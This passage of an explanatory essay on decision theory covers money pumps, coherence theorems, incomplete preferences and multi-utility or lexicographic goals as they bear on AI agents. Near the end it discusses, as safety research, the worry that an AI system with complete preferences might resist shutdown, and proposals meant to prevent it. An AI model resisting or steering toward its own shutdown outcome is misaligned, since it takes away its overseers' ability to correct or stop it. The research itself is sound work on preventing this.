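Agents that satisfy every axiom can also end up with less than they could have had. Suppose a trader makes an infinite series of offers, each for more money than the last, but takes everything back and charges a fee if the agent accepts them all. Each trade looks worth making, but an agent that makes all of them loses money. Gustafsson argues that backward induction keeps the agent from accepting every offer. But wherever the agent stops, it could have had more by stopping later, so every strategy that makes a gain is dominated by another. Gustafsson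 therefore takes the sign of irrationality to be paying for something one could have kept for free, rather than missing out on a sure gain. The second premise, that rational agents never follow dominated strategies, has to exclude cases like this.

### Continuity

Suppose someone prefers two chocolate bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. These preferences break the continuity axiom. If they hold a lottery ticket that will almost certainly give them two bars but might kill them, they will pay a fixed amount, say a penny, to remove the risk, whether it is one in a million or one in a trillion.

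Agents that pay a fixed price for any reduction in the probability of a bad outcome do not suffer a sure loss, because they are buying a reduction in a risk they care about. Gustafsson calls the argument against doing so "almost" a money-pump argument and finds it compelling, at least for agents that do not consider some outcomes infinitely better or worse than others. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, calls the behaviour quasi-exploitable and doubts that capable agents would avoid it. An AI system designed to promote wellbeing might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and so pay a fixed price for any reduction in its probability. A swindler might promise such a system infinite value in return for £100, but the system could consider whether the swindler was lying and whether it had a better use for the money.

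The first premise also has a counterexample. An agent could compare lotteries by their chance of the worst outcome, then by their chance of the next worst if those are equal, and so on. If its preferences over outcomes are complete and transitive, its preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but break continuity. No scalar utility function therefore represents the agent as maximising expected utility. Gustafsson reports that no one can pump this agent for a sure loss.

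### The theorems people cite

Writers on AI have often claimed that theorems already establish the first premise. In an early example, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. He aimed to derive expected utility from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities instead of assuming the axioms.

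In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the cited results, often called coherence theorems. He concluded that none of them states that agents who can't be represented as expected utility maximisers are liable to follow dominated strategies.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem each connect a set of axioms with expected utility. Neither shows that agents that break the axioms can be exploited. To show that, we have to add money-pump arguments and accept all their assumptions.

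Dutch book arguments involve losses, but they concern beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. It will pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it stays dry. It has spent £1.20 and will get back exactly £1. An agent willing to bet at the odds its beliefs suggest can avoid such sure losses only if those beliefs obey the laws of probability. But an agent whose beliefs obey these laws can still have cyclic preferences about coffee.

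The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest to what the argument needs. Suppose that carrying an umbrella scores 6 in any weather, leaving it at home scores 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry, and carrying a broken umbrella scores 5 in any weather. Carrying the broken umbrella is dominated, because carrying the working one scores higher whatever the weather. Carrying the working umbrella has the highest expected score if the chance of rain is above 40%, and leaving it at home does if the chance is lower. In general, if there are finitely many circumstances and policies, and the agent may choose between policies at random, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances.

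However, the theorem assumes that we can already score every result on a single scale. Someone who cares about staying dry and about having their hands free, but has no exchange rate between the two, has no score of 6 to begin with. The theorem therefore shows that an agent needs probabilities if it has utilities, but not that it needs utilities.

Thornley found two gaps in Omohundro's derivation. Omohundro assumes that an agent without preference cycles must have a complete and transitive ranking, and he leaves out continuity. The agent that compares lotteries by their worst outcomes shows that the second gap is real.

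Some defenders of the original argument object to Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem. It is easy to prove, for example, that an agent that cannot be money-pumped will not pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. This is a theorem about coherence in the ordinary sense, but it only rules out cycles, which many agents other than utility maximisers also avoid. Other defenders reply that a short summary of a theorem never lists all its assumptions, and that the case for expected utility was always that many separate results support it. That convergence is weaker evidence if the results share an assumption, and all of those that lead to a utility function assume completeness.

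The most direct defence is that agents must have complete and transitive preferences to avoid losing money, so the complete class theorem applies to them. A trader can charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny a trade. If an agent has no preference between two goods, the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump, since the agent has no reason to object. But an agent with no reason to refuse a swap may also have no reason to accept it, so the argument shows only that the agent could lose money.

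In 2026 Levine still introduces the von Neumann–Morgenstern result as "the classical coherence theorem".

### Will capable agents avoid exploitation?

Bales examines the second premise as a prediction about artificial general intelligence (AI systems roughly as capable as humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks). The argument for the premise is that developers will work hard to make such systems competent, and that being exploitable makes a system less competent. Bales accepts that this work may make the systems less exploitable, but not that it will make them immune to exploitation.

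Some successful institutions are exploitable because their preferences are cyclic. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company board. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, its preferences are cyclic even though each member's are transitive. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards vote this way. Bales infers that being exploitable does little harm in practice, or that voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

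Immunity to money pumps is of limited use. An agent with cyclic preferences about a rare mineral loses nothing unless someone knows about those preferences, wants to exploit them and can get hold of the mineral. Competition may even help the agent, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by the economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences do not fit expected utility theory. Satisfying the axioms also gives no protection against fraud, threats or trading on better information, which are the usual ways of exploiting people.

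Immunity also has drawbacks. Developers could spend the same effort on something else, such as helping a system understand financial markets. If a system with cyclic preferences builds a successor without them, the successor will sometimes spend resources on changes that the original considers to be for the worse. For example, if the original prefers C to A but the successor prefers A to C, the successor will spend resources to get A instead of C.

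The largest drawback of satisfying the axioms may be the computation required. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a result by the economist Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can both satisfy the axioms and maximise its utility in a reasonable amount of time. The agent can instead break the axioms and approximately maximise its utility. If it insists on satisfying them, it can lose what it values, because its choices may not be even approximately the best by its original utility function.

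Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. It is still plausible that the threat of exploitation pushes capable agents towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, but mainly in situations that they often meet and in which someone is likely to exploit them.

We would learn little even from the original conclusion alone, since any behaviour fits some utility function. Bales points out that restricting the utility function does not solve this, because we could still explain almost any choice by attributing strange beliefs to the agent. We would also have to know something about its probabilities, such as that they roughly follow the evidence. Bales suggests looking for limits on the utility function by studying the systems that current training methods produce, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have simple goals.

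## Can an agent leave some options unranked without losing by it?

Suppose someone can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. We can check whether they are indifferent by adding a dollar to the egg, which philosophers call the small-improvement test. If they were indifferent, they would now prefer the egg with the dollar, just as they would if we added a dollar to one of two equal pots of money. If they still prefer neither, they have a preferential gap.

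No utility function can represent someone with this gap. The album would need the same utility as the egg, and also the same utility as the egg plus a dollar. But the egg plus a dollar needs a higher utility than the egg alone.

A gap differs from a tie in practice only because slightly improving or worsening one of the options doesn't create a preference between them. Gustafsson points out that relabelling all of an expected utility maximiser's ties as gaps would make the agent no easier to exploit.

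The test also assumes some rationality. Someone might be indifferent between the egg and the album and also between the album and the egg with a dollar. Their preferences would have no gap but would violate transitivity. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out exactly which rationality conditions such tests need to reveal incompleteness. It suggests that the examples threaten the possibility of rational choice only if the agent's preferences are complete.

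### Why people doubt completeness

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, in a passage quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023). He thought that completeness, like some of the other axioms, describes real people inaccurately, but that, unlike them, it is also hard to accept as a standard for how people should choose. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (Duarte, 2026) quotes the same passage as a reason to drop the axiom and use a family of utility functions instead of one.

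In one of Aumann's examples, someone chooses between a cup of cocoa and a lottery that yields either coffee or tea. They may prefer the cocoa if the lottery will probably yield coffee, and the lottery if it will probably yield tea. Completeness and continuity together imply that the person is indifferent at some exact probability. It is at least as natural to think that the person does not rank the two over a range of probabilities.

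Gustafsson replies that completeness does not require anyone to store a ranking of every pair of options. A calculator doesn't store every sum, but it has a method for working out any sum it is given. Similarly, a person needs only a method that would rank any two options they compared. This answers the worry about limited memory, but it gives no reason to think that a person's way of weighing an egg against an album always produces an answer, or that it should.

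Some philosophers instead interpret the examples as cases where the person's preferences are complete but indeterminate, so there is no fact about which complete ranking the person has. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that the standard money-pump argument for transitivity works on this interpretation, but fails if rational agents may have real gaps in their preferences.

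### The money pump for completeness

The basic pump comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Let A be the egg, A− the egg less a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and knows that it will get two offers:

1. Swap A for B.
2. If it accepted the first offer, swap B for A−.

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences. But if it makes both, it ends up with the egg and a dollar less, when it could have kept the egg for free.

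The agent doesn't have to make both swaps. It may equally well stop at the album, in which case the trader has only exchanged an album for an egg. The cyclic agents of the previous section preferred every trade that led to their loss, whereas this agent merely lacks a preference against the trades.

Thornley suggests that the agent can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A, it will not accept A−, so it keeps the album. It does not prefer A− to the album, so keeping the album does not go against its preferences.

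Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it knows the coming offers and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between C and D. The policy could conflict with its preferences only if the agent preferred C to D but had to take D because C was worse than A. By transitivity, D would then also be worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would not have turned down A.

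### A pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson objects that the policy treats a sunk cost as a reason. When the agent chooses between the album and A−, it can no longer have A. Decision-tree separability implies that what it gave up earlier should not matter, so choosing A− at that point would not be irrational.

But it is irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free, so Gustafsson argues that the first swap is irrational. An agent that made both swaps would regret giving up the egg, and Gustafsson thinks the rationality of this first choice cannot depend on what the agent does later. On this view, the agent should refuse to give up the egg even if it would have kept the album.

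This caution protects the agent from Chang's pump but exposes it to another one. The agent again starts with the egg, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

1. Pay $1 to keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 to keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the agent might keep the egg or pay $1 for the album. Declining the third offer therefore risks paying $1 for the album, with no chance of anything the agent prefers to the free album, so a cautious agent accepts. That makes the second offer a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and the agent might choose either. Declining the first offer then risks losing $2, with no chance of anything the agent prefers to the egg less $1. So the agent pays $1 at the start, even though it could have kept the egg for free by declining all four offers.

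An agent that follows Thornley's policy does not lose any money here. If it declines to pay $1 for the egg, it will not later pay $2, and if it declines the free album, it will not later pay for it. It ends up with either the egg or the album at no cost. If it knows that it follows the policy, it also knows that it does not face the risks the cautious agent pays to avoid.

Gustafsson's argument is meant to apply even to an agent that is certain how it will break ties, because separability still allows it to choose the worse option. The dispute therefore depends on separability, as the disputes about transitivity and independence did. This is a serious disagreement about whether the agent is rational, but the policy is enough to keep the agent from losing anything.

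### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this kind of policy into a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, or DSM, and proves what it guarantees. At each point, an agent that follows DSM does the following:

- It looks at all the plans still open to it and eliminates any that it strictly disprefers to another. If it is indifferent between a remaining plan and an eliminated one, it eliminates that plan too.
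- Among the plans that are left, it picks any that was not strictly worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point.

In Chang's pump, once the agent has the album, the second step excludes A− because the agent could have kept A, which was better.

Petersen does not assume that preferences are transitive, so the rule eliminates ties. Suppose that someone prefers wine to beer, is indifferent between beer and cider, and has no view on how wine compares with cider. They eliminate beer because wine is better, and then cider because it is no better than beer.

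Petersen assumes Suzumura consistency instead of transitivity. This condition excludes any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. For example, an agent that prefers coffee to tea and tea to water can leave coffee and water unranked, but it cannot like water at least as much as coffee. Preferences satisfy the condition exactly when some complete and transitive ranking agrees with all of them.

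Petersen distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. Chang's money pump raises doubt only about whether agents with unranked options are opportunistic.

When there is no uncertainty, a Suzumura-consistent agent is unexploitable even if it never thinks ahead. If it plans ahead with DSM, it is also opportunistic. Any plan it now finds acceptable will stay acceptable as it carries the plan out, and it will never accept a continuation it would have rejected at the start.

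When outcomes are uncertain, the agent may still be unlucky, so the guarantee applies to plans as they look in advance. If the agent picks the best plan it can see at each point, Petersen has to assume that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This assumption fails if, for example, someone predicts the agent's later choice and uses the prediction to decide whether to put money in a box. If the agent instead uses backward induction, treating each way of breaking a future tie as a separate case, DSM works without the assumption.

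The proofs also assume that the agent has precise probabilities and stable preferences, and chooses among finitely many plans. Agents with complete preferences need much the same conditions to plan well, so these assumptions do not count against incomplete preferences in particular.

### The case for completing preferences

DSM shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such an agent would still do better without the gaps, and will therefore tend to commit itself to more complete preferences. Wentworth had earlier defended the opposite view, using the example of someone who will not trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom.

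In their new example, John and David have to share a pizza. They get three chances to swap it for one with a randomly chosen topping, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have a gap between anchovy and each of these because their tastes conflict. John objects to swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David objects to swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom when they could have reached pepperoni by way of anchovy.

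Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract. John agrees not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David agrees, with some probability, not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. They draw the random number when they sign. The right probability depends on the odds of each offer. Suppose that they start with cheese and that each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. If David gives up the veto with probability 7/9, the chances of ending up with each pizza are as follows:

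| Topping | John's utility | David's utility | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The contract only moves 4.8 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both of them prefer. Each person's expected utility rises from 3.024 to 3.072.

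The same trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between a third option and both of them. It can add preferences for the third option over the worse one and for the better option over the third, choosing the probabilities so that it gets the third option as often as before. If there is no such trio, we can treat every gap as a tie, and a utility function then represents the preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent has an incentive to change its preferences unless they are those of a utility maximiser.

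They acknowledge several problems. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they did, they might accept a worse pizza because many people want to swap for it, and the value of each pizza would change as time ran out. They might also disagree about which offers are likely, and then there may be no contract both want to sign, though bets or insurance could perhaps make up for this.

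### Is it the gaps or the veto?

Thornley replies that the veto rule causes the loss. Suppose the agent knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. Keeping the mushroom pizza is then worse than making both swaps, so an agent that compares whole plans will make both, or at least the first. It does not need a contract, and it can still leave mushroom and anchovy unranked when nothing else is on offer.

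Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. But an agent can compare plans if it has probabilities for the offers. If it would swap anchovy for pepperoni and has an even chance of being able to, then taking the anchovy pizza is a lottery with equal chances of pepperoni and anchovy. If the agent prefers this lottery to mushroom, or mushroom to the lottery, it can act on that preference. If it has a gap between them, neither choice is dominated.

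The numbers in the pizza example support this reply. If John and David made both kinds of swap whenever they could, John's expected utility would be 3.104 and David's 3.056, compared with 3.024 for each under the veto rule. If they chose their plan by DSM, and preferred any plan that gave both of them more expected utility, they would therefore reject the veto rule from the start.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument fits another situation better, in which a designer or natural selection shapes an agent that cannot look ahead. Even there, completing its preferences does not always help. Suppose that a short-sighted agent has to choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an improved A, and half the time, choosing A would have led to an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the probability that it misses an improvement is

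0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is, so it makes no difference whether the designer fixes the choice. If the first case has a probability of 0.6, the designer can reduce the risk to 0.4 by making the agent always choose B. Giving the agent foresight would reduce the risk to zero.

So an agent can leave some options unranked without necessarily losing by it. Selection could still favour complete preferences in environments where foresight takes a lot of resources and some opportunities are much more common than others.

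### Does the agent become a maximiser anyway?

Wentworth has another objection, which is harder to dismiss. An agent that follows DSM picks a plan at the start and keeps to it. From then on, it behaves as if it had complete preferences with that plan at the top, so it may have avoided losses only by completing its preferences when it picked the plan.

Petersen answers by distinguishing what an agent does from what its preferences require. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will arrive there. This does not show that it prefers hay, because it could just as well have set off towards the water.

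Repeated choices can distinguish an agent that leaves options unranked from one that is indifferent between them. When the agent chooses among an egg, an egg with a dollar and an album, it sometimes takes the egg with a dollar and sometimes the album, but never the plain egg. If it were indifferent between the two it takes, it would have to prefer the album to the plain egg. Yet it sometimes takes the plain egg when offered only that and the album, so no utility function over the prizes fits its choices.

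The agent has less freedom when it can see all the choices coming. Suppose it has a gap between concert and theatre tickets, so that it prefers neither, even when one of them comes with an extra dollar. Today it can have a concert ticket, or a theatre ticket and $1. Tomorrow it can have a theatre ticket, or a concert ticket and $1. If it takes the concert ticket today and the theatre ticket tomorrow, it ends up with one of each, but the opposite choices would give it one of each and $2. If it cares only about what it ends up with, DSM excludes the first plan. An agent that takes the concert ticket today therefore has to take the concert ticket tomorrow as well, and it will look to an observer as though it prefers concerts.

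Petersen would say that the agent's preferences have not changed, since it accepted this constraint when it chose the plan. That is true, but Wentworth is right that people affected by the agent may care more about what it does than about what else it could have done. The more choices an agent foresees and treats as a single problem, the more it will behave within that problem as if it had a consistent ranking.

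The agent may also face choices that it did not foresee. Petersen uses the word "trammelling" for the way past choices can reduce the options that the agent is free to pick. Unforeseen choices cause no trammelling if they lead only to outcomes that the agent already knew about, but new outcomes can cause some. Suppose the agent turns down a fine meal for a concert ticket, and then someone unexpectedly offers it a slightly worse meal in exchange for the ticket. The agent leaves the ticket unranked against both meals, but it must now keep the ticket because the new meal is worse than the one it turned down.

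Petersen proves a limit on this effect for trees without chance events. Suppose the outcomes fall into separate groups, such as meals, tickets and books, and the agent ranks everything within a group but nothing across groups. However many choices it faces, the agent will always pick arbitrarily between at least as many outcomes as there are groups. Roughly, these are the best meal, the best ticket and the best book.

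The limit requires comparability to be transitive, which is a strong assumption. John and David can compare sausage with mushroom and sausage with anchovy, but not mushroom with anchovy, so the theorem does not cover their preferences. It also doesn't cover someone who can't choose between an egg and an album but would take the egg over the album if the egg came with a million dollars.

The proposal that prompted this debate does use preferences with sharply separate groups. Thornley suggests training AI systems to have a preferential gap between any two courses of events in which they are shut down at different times. A slight improvement to the longer course could give a system with complete preferences a reason to resist shutdown, but it gives no such reason to a system with a gap. Wentworth worries that a system might pick a plan in which it is shut down, or one in which it is not, and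 then act to bring that outcome about. Petersen agrees that gaps alone are not enough to prevent this, and Thornley's proposal adds further conditions on how the system chooses.

The proposal also partly answers a critic who commented on Thornley's 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*. The critic found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent and economically useful system that lacks it. Thornley has described what such a system would be like and why someone might want to build it, but has not produced one.

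Thornley also acknowledges that an agent with gaps may have no reason to keep them. If it comes to prefer the egg to the album, it will choose the egg, and its earlier self would not have minded. Some defenders of expected utility now claim only that wherever we can build a capable agent with gaps, we can build an equally capable and often simpler one without them. This may be a good reason to expect complete preferences, but in giving it they concede that capable agents do not need them.

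### Lotteries over unranked options

An agent with gaps in its preferences also has to decide what to do when chance determines which of its unranked options it gets. Suppose someone cannot rank a career as a lawyer against one as a poet, and an extra dollar for either would not change that. A coin toss will make them a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. They can switch to a lottery that makes them a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, and pays an extra dollar either way.

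Stochastic dominance requires them to prefer switching, because the new lottery gives them the same chance of each career with slightly more money. Statewise maximality does not require this, because they will not prefer being a slightly richer poet to being a lawyer if the coin lands heads, or being a slightly richer lawyer to being a poet if it lands tails.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend stochastic dominance, starting with a case where the agent can rank the outcomes. Anyone who prefers an apple to poison should not mind whether they get the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the other way round. The same goes for an orange and poison. If preferences are transitive and we can ignore any outcome that two lotteries share, then they should also not mind which side of the coin brings the apple and which the orange, even if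 they cannot rank the two fruits. By the same reasoning, the would-be lawyer or poet should not mind which career goes with heads, so switching the careers and adding a dollar to both is an improvement.

Lederman introduced a weaker principle, negative dominance: an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies this principle, but Lederman proves that it conflicts with the independence axiom for many agents with incomplete preferences.

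We can write (4, −2) for gaining four apples and losing two oranges. Suppose that an agent always prefers more of either fruit, and that when only one kind of fruit is at stake, it values a lottery at its average. It has a gap between its present holdings, (0, 0), and each of (4, −2) and (−2, 4). The proof goes as follows:

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good as (0, 0), and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four oranges. By independence, a lottery with equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is also as good as (0, 0).
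2. Replacing (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4), improves the lottery. The agent must now prefer it to (0, 0).
3. An even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2), because only the oranges vary. An even chance of (0, 4) or (−4, 4) is as good as (−2, 4).
4. The agent must therefore prefer an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4) to (0, 0), although it does not prefer either outcome to (0, 0).

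Lederman keeps negative dominance, gives up independence and shows that the resulting theory is consistent. Francis and Gustafsson give up negative dominance instead. They imagine a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays linearly could reasonably prefer the definite offer, because it provides more of both than the gamble does on average, even if they leave it unranked against each of the gamble's two possible packages.

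Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use negative dominance to argue against gaps between the values of outcomes. Suppose the lives of an artist and a banker are incomparable, even if the artist earns slightly more. In one lottery, a coin decides which of two people becomes the artist and which the banker. In another, both become slightly richer artists on heads and bankers on tails. The second lottery gives each person a better prospect, so it seems better overall. Yet none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first, so negative dominance implies that it is not better. They nevertheless think that people who believe in incomparable values would do best to reject negative dominance.

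An agent that satisfies negative dominance can lose out if it evaluates each lottery separately. If it turns down the apple-and-orange lottery 100 times because it prefers neither outcome to what it has, it gives up a roughly 99.9% chance of ending up with more of both fruits. It can avoid this by treating the 100 lotteries as one. Negative dominance then allows it to accept, because it prefers some of the possible totals to what it has now, and it will almost certainly get one of those totals.

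## Are goals better described by several quantities than by one?

No single utility function can represent the preferences of someone who leaves a Fabergé egg and a wedding album unranked, but two functions together can. Suppose both assign 10 to the egg and 11 to the egg with a dollar, while one assigns 20 to the album and the other assigns 0. Both functions rank the egg with a dollar above the egg alone, as the person does. One ranks the album above the egg and the other ranks it below, which represents the person's lack of a ranking between the two.

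Economists call this a multi-utility representation. It consists of a set 𝒰 of utility functions such that

x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in 𝒰.

If all the functions give x and y equal values, the agent is indifferent. If some rank x higher and others rank y higher, it has a preferential gap.

The same idea works for lotteries if we replace each option's utility by its expected utility. Aumann began this line of work in 1962. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the full theorem, which says that some set of utility functions represents an agent's preferences over lotteries in this way if those preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) uses this model for individuals and for a social planner, and notes that it becomes ordinary expected utility when the set contains only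 one function. According to Aryal's *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (2025), Ok had earlier proved a similar result for options without probabilities.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can also have what economists call an Aumann utility, a single function that gives one lottery a higher expected value than another whenever the agent strictly prefers it. The function that gives the album 20 is an example. It never contradicts the person's preferences, but it also ranks the album above the egg, which the person does not. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, strengthened the 2004 result by showing that the set can be chosen so that every function in it is an Aumann utility.

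We should not attach much meaning to any one function in the set. For example, the average of the two functions above gives both the album and the egg 10. Adding this average to the set changes nothing, because it agrees with the two original functions whenever they agree with each other.

A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences but not cyclic ones. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, every function in the set has to give all three the same value, so the set represents the agent as indifferent between them.

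### Weighted sums and their limits

An agent with several utility functions still has to choose when they rank the options differently. Suppose someone scores three flats out of 10 for quiet and for light. The first flat scores (10, 0), the second (0, 10) and the third (4, 4). No flat matches or beats another on both scores, so a rule that ranks one flat above another only when both scores support it leaves all three unranked.

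The usual way to turn the two scores into one is a weighted sum. With weight w on quiet and 1 − w on light, where w is between 0 and 1, the flats score

10w, 10(1 − w) and 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4.

At w = 0.5 the first two flats score 5 each, and at any other weight one of them scores more than 5, so no weighted sum picks the third flat.

Yet many people would take the third flat, since one of the others is pitch dark and the other is unbearably loud. Someone who judges each flat by its lower score gives them 0, 0 and 4, and chooses the third. Someone who adds the square roots of the scores gives them about 3.2, 3.2 and 4, and also chooses the third. Both rules still give each flat a single number, so a scalar utility can represent this choice even though a weighted sum of the scores can't.

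Ranking flats by the lower of their two scores has its own drawback, because it requires the scores to share a scale. This rule ranks (4, 4) above (3, 9), where the first score is for quiet. If we triple the scores for quiet, the flats become (12, 4) and (9, 9), and the order reverses. A weighted sum keeps the same ranking if we divide the weight on quiet by three.

Now suppose an agency also offers a coin toss between the first two flats. There are two ways to extend the lower-score rule to this lottery, and they disagree:

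| Rule | Third flat, (4, 4) | Coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lower score of each outcome, then average | 4 | 0 |
| Average each score, then take the lower average | 4 | 5 |

The first rule is expected utility, with u(quiet, light) = min(quiet, light). It assigns a number to each outcome and averages the numbers, so it satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

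The second rule violates independence. Having either of the first two flats for certain scores 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. By independence, a coin toss between them should be no better than having the first flat for certain, but the agent values the toss at 5. If the toss gives the agent the dark flat, it would rather toss again, and would even pay to do so, unless it can stick to its original plan.

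Weighted sums never favour the third flat because it scores 4 on both quiet and light, while the coin toss averages 5 on each. With finitely many options, if no weighted sum ranks an option best, some lottery over the others has a higher average on every score. If the quiet and light scores are the person's two utility functions in the sense of the 2004 theorem, the person must therefore prefer the coin toss to the third flat. Someone who prefers the third flat must value quiet and light in some other way, such as with diminishing returns.

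### Lexicographic goals

Some goals seem to come in a strict order of priority. A surgeon might choose the operation with the best chance of survival and consider the size of the scar only if the chances are equal. This is called a lexicographic preference, after the way dictionaries order words by their second letter only if the first letters match.

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued function represents a lexicographic preference over all the points (x, y) of a plane. Suppose such a function u existed. For every x, the agent prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0), and we can pick a fraction between them. For any larger x′, the agent prefers (x′, 0) to (x, 1), so the fraction for x′ is larger than the fraction for x. Every real number x would therefore need a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than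 fractions.

If there are finitely many outcomes and no lotteries, a single utility function can represent a ranking that compares x first and uses y only to break ties. For example, if x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 9, the function 10x + y gives every pair its own number, in the right order.

Once we add lotteries, continuity fails even with three outcomes. Let A = (1, 1), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 0), so that the lexicographic agent prefers A to B and B to C. A lottery with probability p of A and 1 − p of C has an average first score of p. The agent prefers B to the lottery if p is below 1 and the lottery to B if p is 1, so no probability makes it indifferent. The function 10x + y gives A, B and C the utilities 11, 10 and 0, so an agent that maximised its expected value would instead take the lottery over B whenever p was above 10/11.

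In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved a version of the theorem that does not assume continuity. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states his result, an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if it ranks lotteries by a list of expected utilities, comparing the first, then the second if the first are equal, and so on. If continuity also holds, one expected utility is enough.

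When an agent uses a second utility only to break ties in the first, the two utilities aren't fully independent. We can add five times the first utility to the second without changing any preference, because tied options all gain the same amount. Adding any of the second utility to the first, however, could change the agent's preferences.

Hausner's theorem does not fix the length of the list, but Shakerinava and colleagues describe a case where two entries are enough. In this case, one outcome is so unsafe that the agent prefers any safe lottery to one with any chance of that outcome, and its preferences over safe lotteries satisfy all four axioms. The agent then ranks lotteries by the probability of avoiding the unsafe outcome and breaks ties with an ordinary utility. In their illustration, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, but goes for the reward at another point where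 both routes are equally safe.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose the same structure for AI systems, with an instruction to shut down taking strict priority over the system's tasks.

The drawback is that the second quantity may hardly ever matter. If the surgeon estimates survival to many decimal places, two operations will almost never tie, so the scar will almost never affect the decision. Treating small differences in the first quantity as ties would avoid this, but it can produce cycles. The coffee drinker who could not taste one extra lump of sugar had this kind of preference, choosing by taste first and by the amount of sugar only when two cups tasted the same.

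Shakerinava and colleagues mention an algorithm that instead allows each objective some slack. If we measure the slack from the best option available, there are no cycles within a single choice, but the result can depend on options the agent rejects. Suppose an agent has three options, with scores (0, 2), (0.6, 1) and (1.2, 0), and a slack of 1 on the first score. It excludes (0, 2), whose first score is more than 1 below the best, and chooses (0.6, 1) for its higher second score. If we remove (1.2, 0), it chooses (0, 2) instead. No utility function over the three options fits both choices.

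### Keeping variables within limits

According to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, a living body survives only if each of its "essential variables", such as its temperature and blood sugar, stays within certain limits. As Heylighen (2026) describes this view in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, achieving a goal means keeping many interconnected variables within limits, rather than reaching a single target or optimising one value.

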